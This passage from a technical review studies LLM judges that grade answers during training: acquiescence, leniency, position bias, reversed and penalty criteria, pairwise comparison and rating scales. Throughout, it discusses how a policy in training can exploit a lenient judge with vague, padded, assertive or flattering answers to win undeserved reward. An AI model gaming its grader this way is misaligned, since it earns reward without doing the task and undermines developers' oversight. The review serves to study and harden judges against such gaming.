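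A reversed criterion should use a word such as "omits" or "leaves out" instead of "does not give". It should also be the opposite of the original, so that every answer meets exactly one of the two.

### Scoring mistakes and hidden biases

Even a judge that reads both questions correctly will look inconsistent if the researcher scores the replies wrongly. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) describes this error in the first version of its benchmark, which measures whether judges give the same verdict when the instructions change. Most of the wordings asked whether a statement was accurate, but one asked whether the response contained factual errors and told the judge to answer "no" if it was accurate.

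The benchmark compared the raw words, so when a judge correctly replied "yes, it is accurate" and "no, it contains no errors", it recorded a contradiction. The mistake became apparent because every judge seemed to contradict itself at almost the same rate. Real misreadings would have varied from model to model, as they did for Han and Kim. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew that version and removed the reversed wording. They also wrote code to convert each reply into a common verdict before comparing, but the new benchmark has no reversed questions to use it on.

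The new version provides a baseline for experiments with reversed questions. It tested 25 judges with pairs of instructions that call for the same reply, such as asking whether a statement is "factually correct" or "accurate". On factual statements, agreement between a judge's two replies averaged 5.7 percentage points lower when the wording changed than when the instructions were identical. Some contradictions between the answers to an original and a reversed question would therefore have occurred without the reversal.

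A judge can also look unbiased when it isn't. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* asked ten models about moral dilemmas in opposite wordings, such as whether they approved or opposed an action. Without reasoning, GPT-5.6 Luna showed almost no net lean towards "yes" or "no". But when labels such as A and B replaced those words, it leaned towards whichever option affirmed the question, by 0.42 on a scale where 1 is the strongest possible lean.

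The most likely explanation is that Luna tends to agree but also tends to avoid the word "yes", and that these tendencies roughly cancel in yes/no questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, had the largest apparent bias, 0.91 towards "no", but nearly all of it came from the word and its position in the list of options. A paired audit that uses "yes" and "no" therefore can't show that a judge is unbiased when it answers "present" or "absent" during training.

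### Penalty criteria in rubrics

Some rubrics already include questions where a yes lowers the score. *PRBench* (2025), a set of legal and financial tasks, gives each criterion a weight from −10 to 10. One example criterion subtracts points if the answer discusses an irrelevant section of the US tax code.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LEXRUBRIC*, use the same range for 12,337 criteria on 649 Chinese legal questions. If $p_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $v_j$ is 1 when the judge says that the answer fits it and 0 otherwise, the score is

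$$R = \frac{\sum_j p_j v_j}{\sum_j \max(p_j, 0)}.$$

The denominator contains only the positive points, so an answer that includes everything and makes no mistakes scores 1. An answer with many mistakes can score below zero.

One exam question concerns a man who receives a flying disc by mistake and then refuses to return it. An answer gets 7 points for saying he did not commit fraud, loses 5 for calling his refusal fraud, and gets 0 if it takes no position. The penalty separates a wrong answer from a noncommittal one, which a rubric with only positive criteria can't do. But the two criteria are not exact opposites, because the judge should reply "no" to both for a noncommittal answer.

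Penalties offset some yes-saying as a side effect. Suppose a rubric has $P$ positive points and $N$ penalty points, and acquiescence raises the judge's yes rate by $a$ on every criterion. The undeserved yeses add $aP$ to the points and take away $aN$, a net gain of

$$a(P - N).$$

With 24 positive points, 5 penalty points and $a = 0.1$, the gain is 1.9 points instead of 2.4. The gain would disappear only if the penalties were worth as much as the positive criteria. Penalties don't offset leniency at all, because a lenient judge raises the score both by giving undeserved credit and by overlooking mistakes.

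When a criterion describes a flaw, the judge has to recognize that "met" is a bad result. The HealthBench instructions in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) tell it to report whether the criterion is met, not whether the response is good. *RubricHub* (2026) adds examples, such as returning "false" when the criterion is "Is overly verbose" and the response is concise, even though the response is good in that respect. Chen and colleagues go further, with several paragraphs on penalties and a closing line that states whether the criterion is a penalty.

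Yazdani and colleagues use a separate prompt for penalties. It tells the judge that it is looking for a mistake, and asks whether that mistake is "PRESENT" or "NOT_PRESENT". A program then turns "PRESENT" into 0 and "NOT_PRESENT" into 1. Giving credit for avoiding a mistake may look more generous than taking points away for making it, but the two differ only by a constant:

$$w(1 - v) = w - wv.$$

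Every answer to the same prompt gets the same extra $w$, so the differences between answers stay the same.

Letting a program decide whether a "yes" raises or lowers the score is sensible, because the judge then only has to report what it sees. But this would not have prevented Claude Haiku's mistake, because Haiku misapplied the negated sentence itself. Explicitly warning the judge that the criterion describes a mistake also reveals which reply favours the answer, so a lenient judge may lean towards that reply.

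It is unclear whether judges assess penalties as accurately as positive criteria. Chen and colleagues found that their judge, Qwen3.6-27B, agreed with legal experts on 79% of criteria, but this figure combines both kinds. Even a separate accuracy figure for penalties could mislead if mistakes are rare, so a developer would need to know what share of real mistakes the judge catches.

Penalties also make another result from Bagaria and colleagues harder to interpret. They trained a small classifier to predict the judge's verdict from the text of a criterion alone, without the answer. Its accuracy, adjusted for how common each verdict was, was 80% to 88%, and words such as "fail" and "not" were associated with a verdict of "no". The judge may be reacting to the wording, but some of the pattern may reflect good judging, because penalty criteria often contain such words and "no" is the correct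 verdict whenever the answer avoids the mistake.

### Combining two verdicts

After a judge answers both questions, the developer has to combine the two replies into one score. If the replies agree about the answer, the developer can score according to that answer. If they conflict, the developer can average them, refuse credit, or ask a stronger judge. The studies above don't compare these rules, but a small example with invented numbers shows how they differ.

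Suppose a judge checks 1,000 criteria, of which the answers truly meet 400. It replies to the original and the reversed question in separate calls, with these results:

| | Both replies favour the answer | Replies conflict | Both replies go against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 met criteria | 330 | 60 | 10 |
| 600 unmet criteria | 60 | 140 | 400 |

The judge answers yes to both questions in 50 of the 60 conflicts on met criteria and 90 of the 140 on unmet ones, and no to both in the rest. With the original question alone, it would therefore pass 380 of the met criteria and 150 of the unmet ones.

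Suppose also that the stronger judge gets 20% of the conflicts wrong, since these are hard cases, and that each of its calls costs as much as ten ordinary calls. The table counts half credit as half an error.

| Rule | Undeserved credit on unmet criteria | Credit lost on met criteria | Cost in ordinary calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask only the original question | 25.0% | 5.0% | 1,000 |
| Average the two verdicts | 21.7% | 10.0% | 2,000 |
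| Give credit only if both favour the answer | 10.0% | 17.5% | 1,530 |
| Send conflicts to the stronger judge | 14.7% | 5.5% | 4,000 |

Averaging the verdicts from the original and reversed questions also averages the advantage of good work over bad. That advantage is 0.70 with the original question and 0.67 with the reversed one, so the average is 0.68. If the judge reads the reversed question less well, averaging therefore shrinks the typical gap between good and bad work. It can still remove a particular loophole, because the vague warfarin answer gets only half credit and the policy can still score higher by adding the missing dose.

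Giving credit only when both replies favour the answer cuts undeserved credit the most. It takes fewer than two calls per answer on average, because the developer can skip the reversed question whenever the first reply goes against the answer. The judge says yes to 530 of the 1,000 original questions, so the total is 1,530 calls. However, a good answer loses credit whenever the judge misreads either question.

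That may be a fair trade in training, where false accepts directly reward bad work. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) makes the same point but didn't measure the effect. However, a policy learns little from a judge that rejects most good answers.

The stronger judge gives the best overall result in this example, with an advantage of 0.80. Whether it is worth the money depends on how often the replies conflict. If the share of conflicts is $c$ and a call to the stronger judge costs as much as $k$ ordinary calls, each criterion costs $2 + ck$. Using the stronger judge for everything costs $k$, so asking both ways saves money only if

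$$c < 1 - \frac{2}{k}.$$

With $k = 10$, asking the question both ways first saves calls only if the judge contradicts itself less than 80% of the time. Qwen3-VL-32B contradicted itself on 22.5% of the forbidden features, so it would need an average of 4.25 calls instead of 10. Bagaria's judge exceeded the limit, giving the same verdict to both versions of the question on 83% of the criteria for Gemma's answers, so a developer would do better to replace it than to ask it both ways.

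A developer could halve the number of calls by putting both questions in one prompt. But the judge would then see its first reply while writing the second, and could make the two match without checking the answer again. The replies would conflict less often, and the remaining conflicts would be less useful for identifying doubtful verdicts.

Every rule gives full credit for the 60 unmet criteria on which both replies favour the answer. The judge is wrong about these criteria but consistent, so they never reach the stronger judge. They make up 10% of the unmet criteria, so none of these rules can bring the rate of undeserved credit below 10% in this example. If the judge were purely lenient, all the undeserved credit would be of this kind, and asking the question both ways would double the number of calls to the judge without removing any of it.

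## Does making the judge choose between alternatives help?

A judge that has to choose between alternatives has no assertion to agree with, so acquiescence largely disappears. Leniency mostly remains, because a judge that overrates an answer will still choose the option that favours it. The format also introduces a bias towards whichever option comes first or last.

Developers use forced choice in two ways. They can show the judge one answer and ask which of two opposed descriptions fits it, such as "gives the maximum daily dose" or "leaves out the maximum daily dose". Or they can show it two answers and ask which is better, which is called pairwise judging.

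### Two descriptions of one answer

Making the judge choose between opposed descriptions should help about as much as asking a question both ways. In the model of the two faults, acquiescence ($a$) then has no effect, but leniency ($l$) still raises the share of favourable choices from $q$ to $q + l$. For instance, the judges of programming feedback chose between "valid" and "invalid" and still called most of the invalid comments valid.

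In practice, a judge that has to choose between alternatives still leans somewhat towards what the question suggests. In *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) gave eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, up to 105 short moral stories in six languages. In some prompts, the models had to answer yes or no to a question such as "Was what Finn did wrong?" In others, they had to answer the same question with a letter that stood for a full statement. The researchers also reversed each question to ask whether the act was right.

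With yes/no replies, every model leaned towards "no" in every language, and $a$ averaged −0.11. With lettered statements, the models leaned by 0.05 towards the statement listed second and by 0.08 towards the statement that repeated the question's term. The lean towards the repeated term looks like mild acquiescence. Swapping the order of the statements doesn't remove it, because it depends on the question's wording. A judge's prompt could avoid it by asking a question that names neither quality, such as "Which statement describes the answer?"

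Lettered statements worked clearly better than yes-or-no questions when the question was negative. When the model was asked "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?", its opening "yes" or "no", read by a fixed rule, conflicted with the rest of its sentence in 31% of replies, compared with 3% for the plain question. Conflicts did not increase in this way when the model answered with a letter. A developer who has to use a negated criterion would therefore do better to spell out both alternatives than to ask for a yes or no.

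The order of the descriptions matters too. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) had six open models score single answers by picking from a list of five descriptions. They rotated the list so that each description appeared equally often in each position, so an unbiased judge would pick each position 20% of the time. On a set of news summaries, Gemma 3 27B picked the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. The smaller of two gpt-oss models favoured the first position, and the larger one showed almost no preference.

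Cutting the list to two descriptions didn't help. For five of the six judges, the bias was weakest with three or five descriptions. Averaging over a few random orders helped the strongly biased judges, and three orders improved their agreement with people about two-thirds as much as ten did.

If the favourable description always comes first, forced choice may make a judge more generous. Braun's English two-option questions always listed the affirmative option first. GPT-4o chose that option 63% of the time but said yes to only 37% of the matching yes/no questions. Switching from two options to yes/no raised the number of correct rejections by 20% to 181%, depending on the model, but also raised the number of wrong ones.

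A developer can also leave out the printed options and let the judge answer in its own words. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* did this with moral dilemmas, using a separate model to record which side each reply took. Two recording models from different families agreed on 99.3% of the replies. Without options, their labels and order can't influence the judge, but a lenient judge would still write a lenient verdict.

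### What cancels when a judge compares two answers

Pairwise judging at least has the potential to reduce leniency. Suppose that answer $X$ has true quality $q_X$, that the judge overrates every answer by $l$, and that it overrates $X$ by a further $e_X$ because of something particular to that answer. Its impression of $X$ is then $q_X + l + e_X$. It prefers $X$ to $Y$ when

$$(q_X + l + e_X) - (q_Y + l + e_Y) = (q_X - q_Y) + (e_X - e_Y) > 0.$$

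The shared leniency $l$ cancels, but the extra leniency does not. Acquiescence does not enter the formula as long as the developer asks "Which answer is better?" rather than "Is answer A better than answer B?"

Of the three warfarin answers, the judge scored the silent and the full ones correctly. It gave the vague answer 1.0 instead of the 0.5 it deserved, so the extra leniency for that answer is 0.5.

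| Pair | Difference in true quality | Difference in extra leniency | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague against silent | 0 | +0.5 | Vague wins |
| Vague against full | −0.5 | +0.5 | Toss-up |
| Full against silent | +0.5 | 0 | Full wins |

The ranking matches the one from single-answer scores. If the vague answer also sounds confident enough to earn another 0.1, it ranks above the full answer.

The shared leniency already cancels out when the training algorithm compares the scores of, say, 16 answers to the same prompt, so removing it is less useful than it sounds. Pairwise judging also loses some information, because a judge that only picks the better of two answers can't report that both are bad.

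Pairwise judging can still help if seeing two answers together reduces the extra leniency. A judge that reads a dose in one answer may notice that the other has none. But a confident tone may also impress the judge more when it stands next to a cautious one. The formula can't be used to determine which effect is larger.

### Answers that look better than they are

Many irrelevant features of an answer can make a judge more lenient. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, list length, citations, attractive formatting, flattery and a confident tone, among others. They use "bias" only when such a feature sways the verdict, and call a judge's failure to notice a mistake an error. The distinction helps in diagnosing a judge, but a policy can exploit either fault.

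Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested whether irrelevant features sway pairwise judges more than judges that score one answer at a time. They used pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions often used to test judges. Each judge first stated its preference. Another model then rewrote the losing answer to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering to the user, and the judge decided again. The table shows how often this changed the preference, averaged over the three features.

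| Judge | Single-answer scores | Pairwise judging |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.3% | 32.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.8% | 37.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.2% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 8.9% | 32.3% |

The overall averages were about 9% and 35%, and the larger models did no better than the smaller ones. The judges saw every pair in both orders, so a preference for one position doesn't explain the difference.

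A low rate of changed preferences doesn't prove that a judge is accurate. A judge that gave every answer 6 out of 7 would have a rate of zero, however much an answer improved or got worse. MT-Bench also has no objective measure of quality to show whether the rewriting made some answers better.

A second test, by Tripathi and colleagues, avoids part of this problem. They built pairs of answers that followed the same program-checkable formatting instructions equally well, and told the judges to consider nothing else. Judges who scored each answer separately gave both the same score in 85% to 93% of the pairs. When asked to compare the two answers, judges called a tie in only 2% to 7% of pairs, although the prompt allowed ties, so they were usually picking a winner on irrelevant grounds.

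*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) found the same tendency to avoid ties in two small OpenAI models. When the models scored pairs of good answers separately, the average gap was 0.19 points out of 10 for one model and 0.36 for the other. They still picked winners when they compared the answers directly, and over 50 repetitions an average of 13.6% of verdicts differed from the same model's majority verdict. Yagubyan deliberately chose closely matched answers and shuffled their order, so the verdicts would probably be more consistent on a typical set of answers.

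An older study, *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024), measured judges' accuracy on ordinary answers from MT-Bench and misleading ones from the adversarial part of LLMBar. In LLMBar, one answer follows the user's instruction and the other looks better but departs from it. The table shows how often each judge agreed with people.

| Judge | Ordinary, single scores | Ordinary, pairwise | Misleading, single scores | Misleading, pairwise |
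|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51.6% | 60.7% | 52.4% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 61.7% | 67.2% | 78.1% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4 | 54.6% | 67.9% | 82.8% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o | 52.3% | 69.4% | 87.8% | 85.9% |

For every judge in the table, pairwise judging was better on ordinary answers and worse on misleading ones. The scoring method probably exaggerates pairwise judging's advantage on ordinary answers, because Jeong and colleagues used those scores as the judges wrote them, which often produces ties. On misleading answers, they used a finer score calculated from the probabilities of the possible ratings.

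The disadvantage on misleading answers shrinks from 16 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 2 for GPT-4o, so it may be small for the best current judges. But LLMBar is a fixed set of answers, whereas a policy in training keeps generating new ones and is rewarded when they mislead its particular judge.

The pairwise judges often chose the bad answer even when their explanations correctly described its weakness. Jeong and colleagues found this in 64 of the 100 wrong verdicts whose explanations they read. This suggested having the judge analyse each answer separately, then compare them with both analyses in view. With this method, GPT-4o mini's accuracy on misleading answers rose from 68.0% to 78.1%, the same as with single scores, but its accuracy on ordinary answers fell from 67.2% to 64.1%. GPT-4o's accuracy hardly changed on either kind of answer.

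### Where comparison does better

Some research suggests that choosing between alternatives does help. *V1* (2026) had gpt-oss-20b write several solutions to each programming problem and then pick out the correct ones. The model picked better when it compared solutions in pairs than when it scored them one at a time. Its individual scores were often too high for plausible but wrong solutions, the same over-acceptance that judges of programming feedback show.

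The formula may explain why the results differ. One model wrote all the solutions to a problem in much the same style, and nobody had made the wrong ones look better. The judge's extra leniency was therefore probably similar for both answers, so correctness would decide most comparisons. In contrast, Tripathi and colleagues deliberately changed the style of one answer, and LLMBar's misleading answers were written to look good despite being wrong.

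Research on grammar offers an extreme case of similar alternatives. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), a review, describes how versions of GPT-3 leaned towards yes when researchers asked whether single sentences were grammatical. On the same sentences, language models came close to a perfect score on most kinds of grammar when researchers checked which of two nearly identical sentences the model found more probable. The two sentences differed in little besides the grammar, so there was hardly anything else to sway the result. (The researchers read the probabilities directly and did not ask the models for a verdict, so this is not quite a test of judging.)

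Newer judges may also be less easily swayed, at least by length. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on MT-Bench. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all of them. But this is an average over ordinary answers, so it doesn't show what happens when someone pads a losing answer, which is closer to what a policy would do.

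### Position bias and order swapping

A judge that compares two answers can favor one position, much as a judge that answers yes/no questions can favor yes (acquiescence). Norman and colleagues tested for this position bias by showing the judge each pair in both orders, so that each answer came first once. An unbiased judge would then pick the first answer half the time. The share of first-answer picks differed from one half by 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.083 for GPT-5.4, 0.125 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Qwen picked the answer in the same position about 69% of the time.

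Repeating a comparison in the same order doesn't reveal position bias. Qwen 3 8B was almost perfectly consistent on such repeats, with a reliability of 0.992, because it kept favouring the same position.

The bias also depends on the material. On JudgeBench, a harder set of questions with objectively correct answers, the median judge changed its verdict on 17% of pairs when the order changed, compared with 9% on MT-Bench. GPT-4o mini's rate was 38% on JudgeBench and 13% on MT-Bench, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their verdicts less often on JudgeBench.

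Claude Haiku 4.5 had a modest bias of 0.041 on MT-Bench. On the news summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), its verdict depended on the order of the summaries in 908 pairs. It picked whichever summary came second in both orders in 794 of those pairs, and whichever came first in only one. Another judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, had only 142 such pairs and a much weaker preference for one position.

The summaries may have been closer in quality. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, notes that position bias is strongest when the answers are similar in quality. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* likewise found that response habits mattered most in moral dilemmas where the model was nearly undecided. This is a problem for training, where the judge compares answers that the same policy has just written to the same prompt, which are likely to be close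 in quality.

Reasoning may help. In the moral dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4.6's lean towards the last option fell from 0.13 to 0.02 (the maximum is 1) when it reasoned at length. Norman and colleagues switched reasoning off in every model that had it, so their figures may make judges that reason look worse than they are.

The usual remedy is to ask twice. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends judging each pair in both orders and, if the preference changes, declaring a tie or asking a person. To see what this does, let $D$ be the judge's total preference for $X$, including extra leniency, and let $f$ be its preference for the first position. The two verdicts then depend on

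$$D + f \quad\text{and}\quad D - f.$$

If $f$ is 0.2, $X$ wins both times only when $D$ is above 0.2. The vague warfarin answer has a $D$ of 0.5 against the silent one, so it still wins. The confident version of the vague answer has a $D$ of 0.1 against the full answer, so it now only ties. But a better answer with a lead of 0.1 also only ties. If the judge reports how strongly it prefers an answer, the developer can instead average $D + f$ and $D - f$, which removes $f$ but keeps small differences, including undeserved ones.

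Order swapping can't remove extra leniency, because it stays with the answer in either position. In the experiment by Tripathi and colleagues, judges who saw both orders still changed their preference in 35% of cases.

Adding more judges helps only if they don't overrate the same answers. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) uses a statistical model to split each verdict into the preference that a panel of judges shares, each judge's own leaning, and the effect of changes such as swapping the order of the answers. The shared preference may be wrong. On LLMBar, the majority of a panel of five judges picked the wrong answer in 37% of pairs. Ba and colleagues then used their model to find the more reliable verdicts without looking at the correct answers, but 24% of the half it rated most reliable were still wrong.

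Swapping the order also doubles the number of judge calls. Comparing each of 16 answers with every other takes 120 calls, or 240 in both orders, while scoring each answer once takes 16. Pairwise verdicts can also be cyclic, with the judge preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. This can't happen in the simple formula, where an answer's extra leniency is the same against every opponent.

### Matching the alternatives

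Employers who use forced choice with job applicants pair statements that are equally flattering. Okada and colleagues tested their own pairs of this kind on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each model answered as 50 invented people with known personalities, twice per person, once honestly and once when told to make a really good impression.

On an ordinary rating scale, the instruction shifted all five traits in the desirable direction for all nine models, and all 45 shifts were statistically significant. With matched pairs, only 4 of the 45 shifts were significant. Matched pairs reduced faking but didn't eliminate it, because some models still shifted by more than a negligible amount.

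The matched pairs also measured personality less accurately than the ratings did. When the models answered honestly, their scores on the pairs correlated less strongly with their assigned personalities, though the correlation stayed above 0.5 for most models. This may be partly because the models made only 30 choices but gave 60 ratings.

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two of the nine models tested, supplied the desirability ratings used to match the pairs, so the pairs were matched by those two models' own standards. Judges also differ in which qualities they rate highly, so a pair of alternatives that is fair for one judge may not be fair for another.

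Two opposed descriptions of one answer can't be matched for how flattering they are. "Gives the maximum daily dose" will always be more flattering than "leaves out the maximum daily dose", because the difference between them is what the developer wants the judge to decide. A developer could ask which of two equally serious omissions the answer comes closer to making, so that the judge couldn't call it perfect. But the reply would show only where the answer is weakest, and the judge would have to name an omission even when the answer is complete.

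With two answers, matching means choosing pairs that get the same extra leniency from the judge, so that $e_X = e_Y$ and only the difference in quality remains. A developer can't choose what the policy writes, but could have another model rewrite both answers in the same plain style and at similar length before the judge sees them. This might remove much of the advantage of an assertive or flattering tone, as long as the rewriting doesn't repair the faults the judge is supposed to find.

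Rewriting the answers in plain prose would do little about the vague warfarin answer, because its advantage comes from what it hints at, not from its tone. "Look out for anything unusual" would still hint at the signs of bleeding. To match answers on how leniently the judge treats such hints, the developer would have to know how much the judge overrates each answer, and could then subtract that amount from the answer's score instead.

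## Do other answer scales and instructions reduce over-acceptance?

Changing the answer options makes a judge only slightly less accepting. Having the judge describe a good result before it sees the work helps much more. Detailed instructions also make judges stricter, though this includes being stricter on some good work.

### More than two answers to one criterion

A developer can turn a yes/no criterion into an item-specific question, much as survey researchers do with agree/disagree statements. Instead of deciding whether the answer gives the maximum daily dose of paracetamol, the judge would say what limit the answer gives, by choosing one of four options:

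1. An exact daily maximum
2. An approximate daily maximum
3. A limit without a figure
4. No limit

The options are balanced, since two include a figure and two don't. A program then gives credit for the first option only. The judge has no assertion to agree with, and it no longer decides how much an answer must include to get credit. An answer that warns against taking too much paracetamol fits the third option, whereas a yes/no judge might accept it.

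A lenient judge can still choose an option that is too favourable. But this list has an option for doubtful cases, which Braun's choice between "valid" and "void" lacks.

Andrade and colleagues tested 28 answer formats on a judge of computer-using agents, and some of the formats had such an option. The formats included success and failure labels, scores from 1 to 10, and true/false statements. One was a balanced list of five options, from very confident that the work was wrong to very confident that it was right, with "uncertain" in the middle. They also reworded the labels and shuffled or reversed their order.

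The judge favoured the top of the scale in almost every format. It passed about 72% of runs with two labels and about 70% with more options, compared with 57% for the benchmarks' scripts. It hardly ever chose "uncertain", even for ambiguous runs. Rewording and reordering the labels didn't remove this bias, so the judge probably overrated the work rather than favouring a particular word or position.

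The number of labels mattered more on some tasks than on others. The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Flash. "Partial success" counts as a failure.

| Format | Web failures caught | Web successes passed | Desktop failures caught | Desktop successes passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success or failure | 36% | 90% | 61% | 99% |
| Partial success added | 47% | 90% | 63% | 97% |
| Partial success added, majority of repeated verdicts | 48% | 92% | 62% | 97% |

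A judge that tends to avoid calling a run a failure can call it a partial success, and the program will still withhold the reward. The third label requires no extra resources, so it is worth including even if it helps only on some tasks. Using more than three labels brought no clear further benefit.

### Ratings instead of verdicts

A rating scale can preserve a difference between answers even when the judge is lenient. With yes/no verdicts, the vague warfarin answer and the full answer both scored 1.0. Suppose the judge instead rates each criterion out of 10, and gives the vague answer 8 on each of the two criteria it doesn't meet and 10 on the other two. The vague answer then scores (1 + 1 + 0.8 + 0.8)/4, or 0.9. That is far above the 0.5 it should get but below the full answer's 1.0, so the policy can raise its reward by adding the missing dose.

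*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared true/false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10 on medical and scientific rubrics. With true/false verdicts, 26% to 38% of pairs of answers to the same question received identical rewards, depending on the policy, judge and subject. Ratings reduced these ties in all eight combinations. Policies trained on ratings scored higher in 10 of 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight that used the stronger judge, gpt-oss-20b, though often by small margins.

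However, measured against the average ratings of three stronger models, both judges mostly became worse at recognising unmet criteria when they used ratings. The policies probably benefited from the finer distinctions that ratings make between answers, rather than from stricter judging.

Ratings have their own biases. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, 2026), language models scored clock drawings from a test for cognitive impairment on a scale from 0 to 5. GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that deserved a 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 that deserved a 5. It did use the top score, giving a 5 to 26 drawings that deserved a 4.

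Some of this could be the statistical illusion seen in essay marking, since human scores contain errors too. But an image model trained on the human scores erred towards the middle on 26% of drawings, compared with 34% for GPT-5. Showing GPT-5 thirty scored examples raised its accuracy from 22% to 52% on drawings that deserved a 5, but only from 35% to 41% on those that deserved a 0, where the bias gives undeserved credit.

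Raising the pass mark can't fully correct generous ratings, because it can't separate good runs from bad ones that have the same score. When Andrade and colleagues asked for a score from 1 to 10, 74% of the scores fell in the top tenth of the scale. They used 605 runs with known outcomes to convert the scores into probabilities and choose the best cut-off, but this raised the share of failures caught only from 37% to 40%.

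Even a scale with equal numbers of steps on each side can distort ratings. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had models rate the toxicity of sentences on four scales, then converted the ratings to a common 1-to-7 range. On the scale from −3 to 3, the models overrated toxicity by an average of 0.31 points, probably because they read zero as "neutral" instead of as the midpoint between harmless and very toxic. Detailed instructions reduced the error. This experiment didn't involve accepting or rejecting answers, but an AI judge that rates answers from −3 to 3 could make the same error.

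### More detailed instructions

Vaugrante and Hagendorff also tested three versions of the instructions on their ten judges of exam answers. The shortest only stated the task. The middle version explained it more fully and included four examples. The longest added principles, a step-by-step procedure and more examples. False accepts made up 81.3% of errors with the shortest version, 73.3% with the middle one and 52.4% with the longest.

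That 28.9-point drop overstates the improvement, because the share also falls when a judge rejects more good answers. The two effects can be separated using the published error counts. Each judge gave about 1,200 verdicts with each version.

| Judge | False accepts, shortest → longest | False rejects, shortest → longest |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 16 → 4 | 9 → 25 |
| GPT-5.5 | 31 → 18 | 7 → 18 |
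| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 74 → 61 | 2 → 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 22 → 22 | 9 → 56 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 19 → 22 | 4 → 54 |
| All ten judges | 330 → 249 | 76 → 226 |

The longest instructions cut false accepts by a quarter but tripled false rejects. If false rejects had stayed at 76, false accepts would have fallen only to 77% of all errors. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro appeared less lenient only because they rejected more good answers. The mid-length instructions produced the fewest errors overall, with 283 false accepts and 103 false rejects.

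Some of the 150 extra false rejects under the longest instructions may have been correct. Of the 150, 125 were on answers for which the majority's verdict counted as the truth. Two-thirds of the set-ups used the shorter instructions, so a judge that correctly rejected a bad answer could have been counted as wrong. On the 47 answers that people decided by hand, the longest instructions reduced false accepts from 297 to 229 and raised false rejects only from 62 to 87.

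The content of the instructions probably matters more than their length. Andrade and colleagues told their judges not to assume that the agent's work was right or wrong, and the judges still accepted too much. Zhang, Li and colleagues wrote a more specific rule, under which a requirement counts as met only if the judge can observe it directly in the answer, and as unmet if the support is indirect, ambiguous or depends on unstated content. This rule is aimed at the kind of credit that the vague warfarin answer received. But the researchers used it to see how easily verdicts change, and did not report whether it reduced false accepts.

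They did find two settings that can make a judge more accepting. Judges that gave the verdict before explaining it recognised more of the criteria that were met but fewer of those that were not. A small judge, Qwen2.5-3B, also said "true" more often when it checked the whole rubric in one call instead of one criterion at a time. The same change affected gpt-oss-20b much less. A developer who checks all the criteria together to save money may therefore make a small judge more lenient.

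### Describing success before seeing the attempt

The largest measured improvement comes from a method that Andrade and colleagues call self-grounded verification. It has two steps:

1. The judge sees the task and the opening screenshot, but none of the agent's actions. It describes how people usually complete such a task.
2. In a separate call, the judge sees the whole run together with its own description. It reasons about the run and gives its verdict.

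A judge that has seen a plausible attempt tends to produce reasons why it is right. The description provides a standard that the attempt can't have influenced. The two-step judge rejected the deodorant run, which the ordinary judge had passed, because the price comparison was missing.

The judge has to write the description and the verdict in separate steps. When Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote both in a single reply, having already seen the run, it caught 49% of web failures, compared with 47% without a description. Splitting the same task into two calls raised the figure to 67%, and using a prompt written specifically for the description raised it to 71%.

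The table shows the effect on five judges over both benchmarks. The last column is the advantage that good work keeps over bad.

| Judge | Failed runs caught | Successful runs passed | Advantage of good work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78% → 87% | 86% → 85% | 0.64 → 0.72 |
| GPT-4.1 | 64% → 78% | 90% → 87% | 0.54 → 0.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55% → 76% | 94% → 88% | 0.49 → 0.64 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% → 65% | 96% → 92% | 0.36 → 0.57 |
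| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 34% → 51% | 96% → 90% | 0.30 → 0.41 |

Every judge caught more failures and passed slightly fewer successes. Some of the lost successes were lucky runs. An agent that buys the first search result without comparing prices passes the benchmark's script if that product is the cheapest, but the two-step judge fails it for not checking. Other losses were the judge's mistakes. In one task, either Ohio or Pennsylvania was an acceptable answer, but the judge required the cheapest option across both states, and the agent ran out of steps looking for it.

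The better verdicts also improved the agents' performance. When the two-step judge could send the web agent back to correct its mistakes, the agent's success rate was 54%, against 46% with the ordinary judge. A robot arm's success rate at hanging up a tool fell from 24% to 16% under the ordinary judge but rose to 32% under the two-step judge.

Giving Gemini 2.5 Flash web search instead of a description did not have the same effect, and it caught only 44% of web failures. With a description from the weaker Flash-Lite model, it caught 69%, almost as many as with its own. Combining descriptions from three model families raised the figure to 76%, though the judge passed slightly fewer successes.

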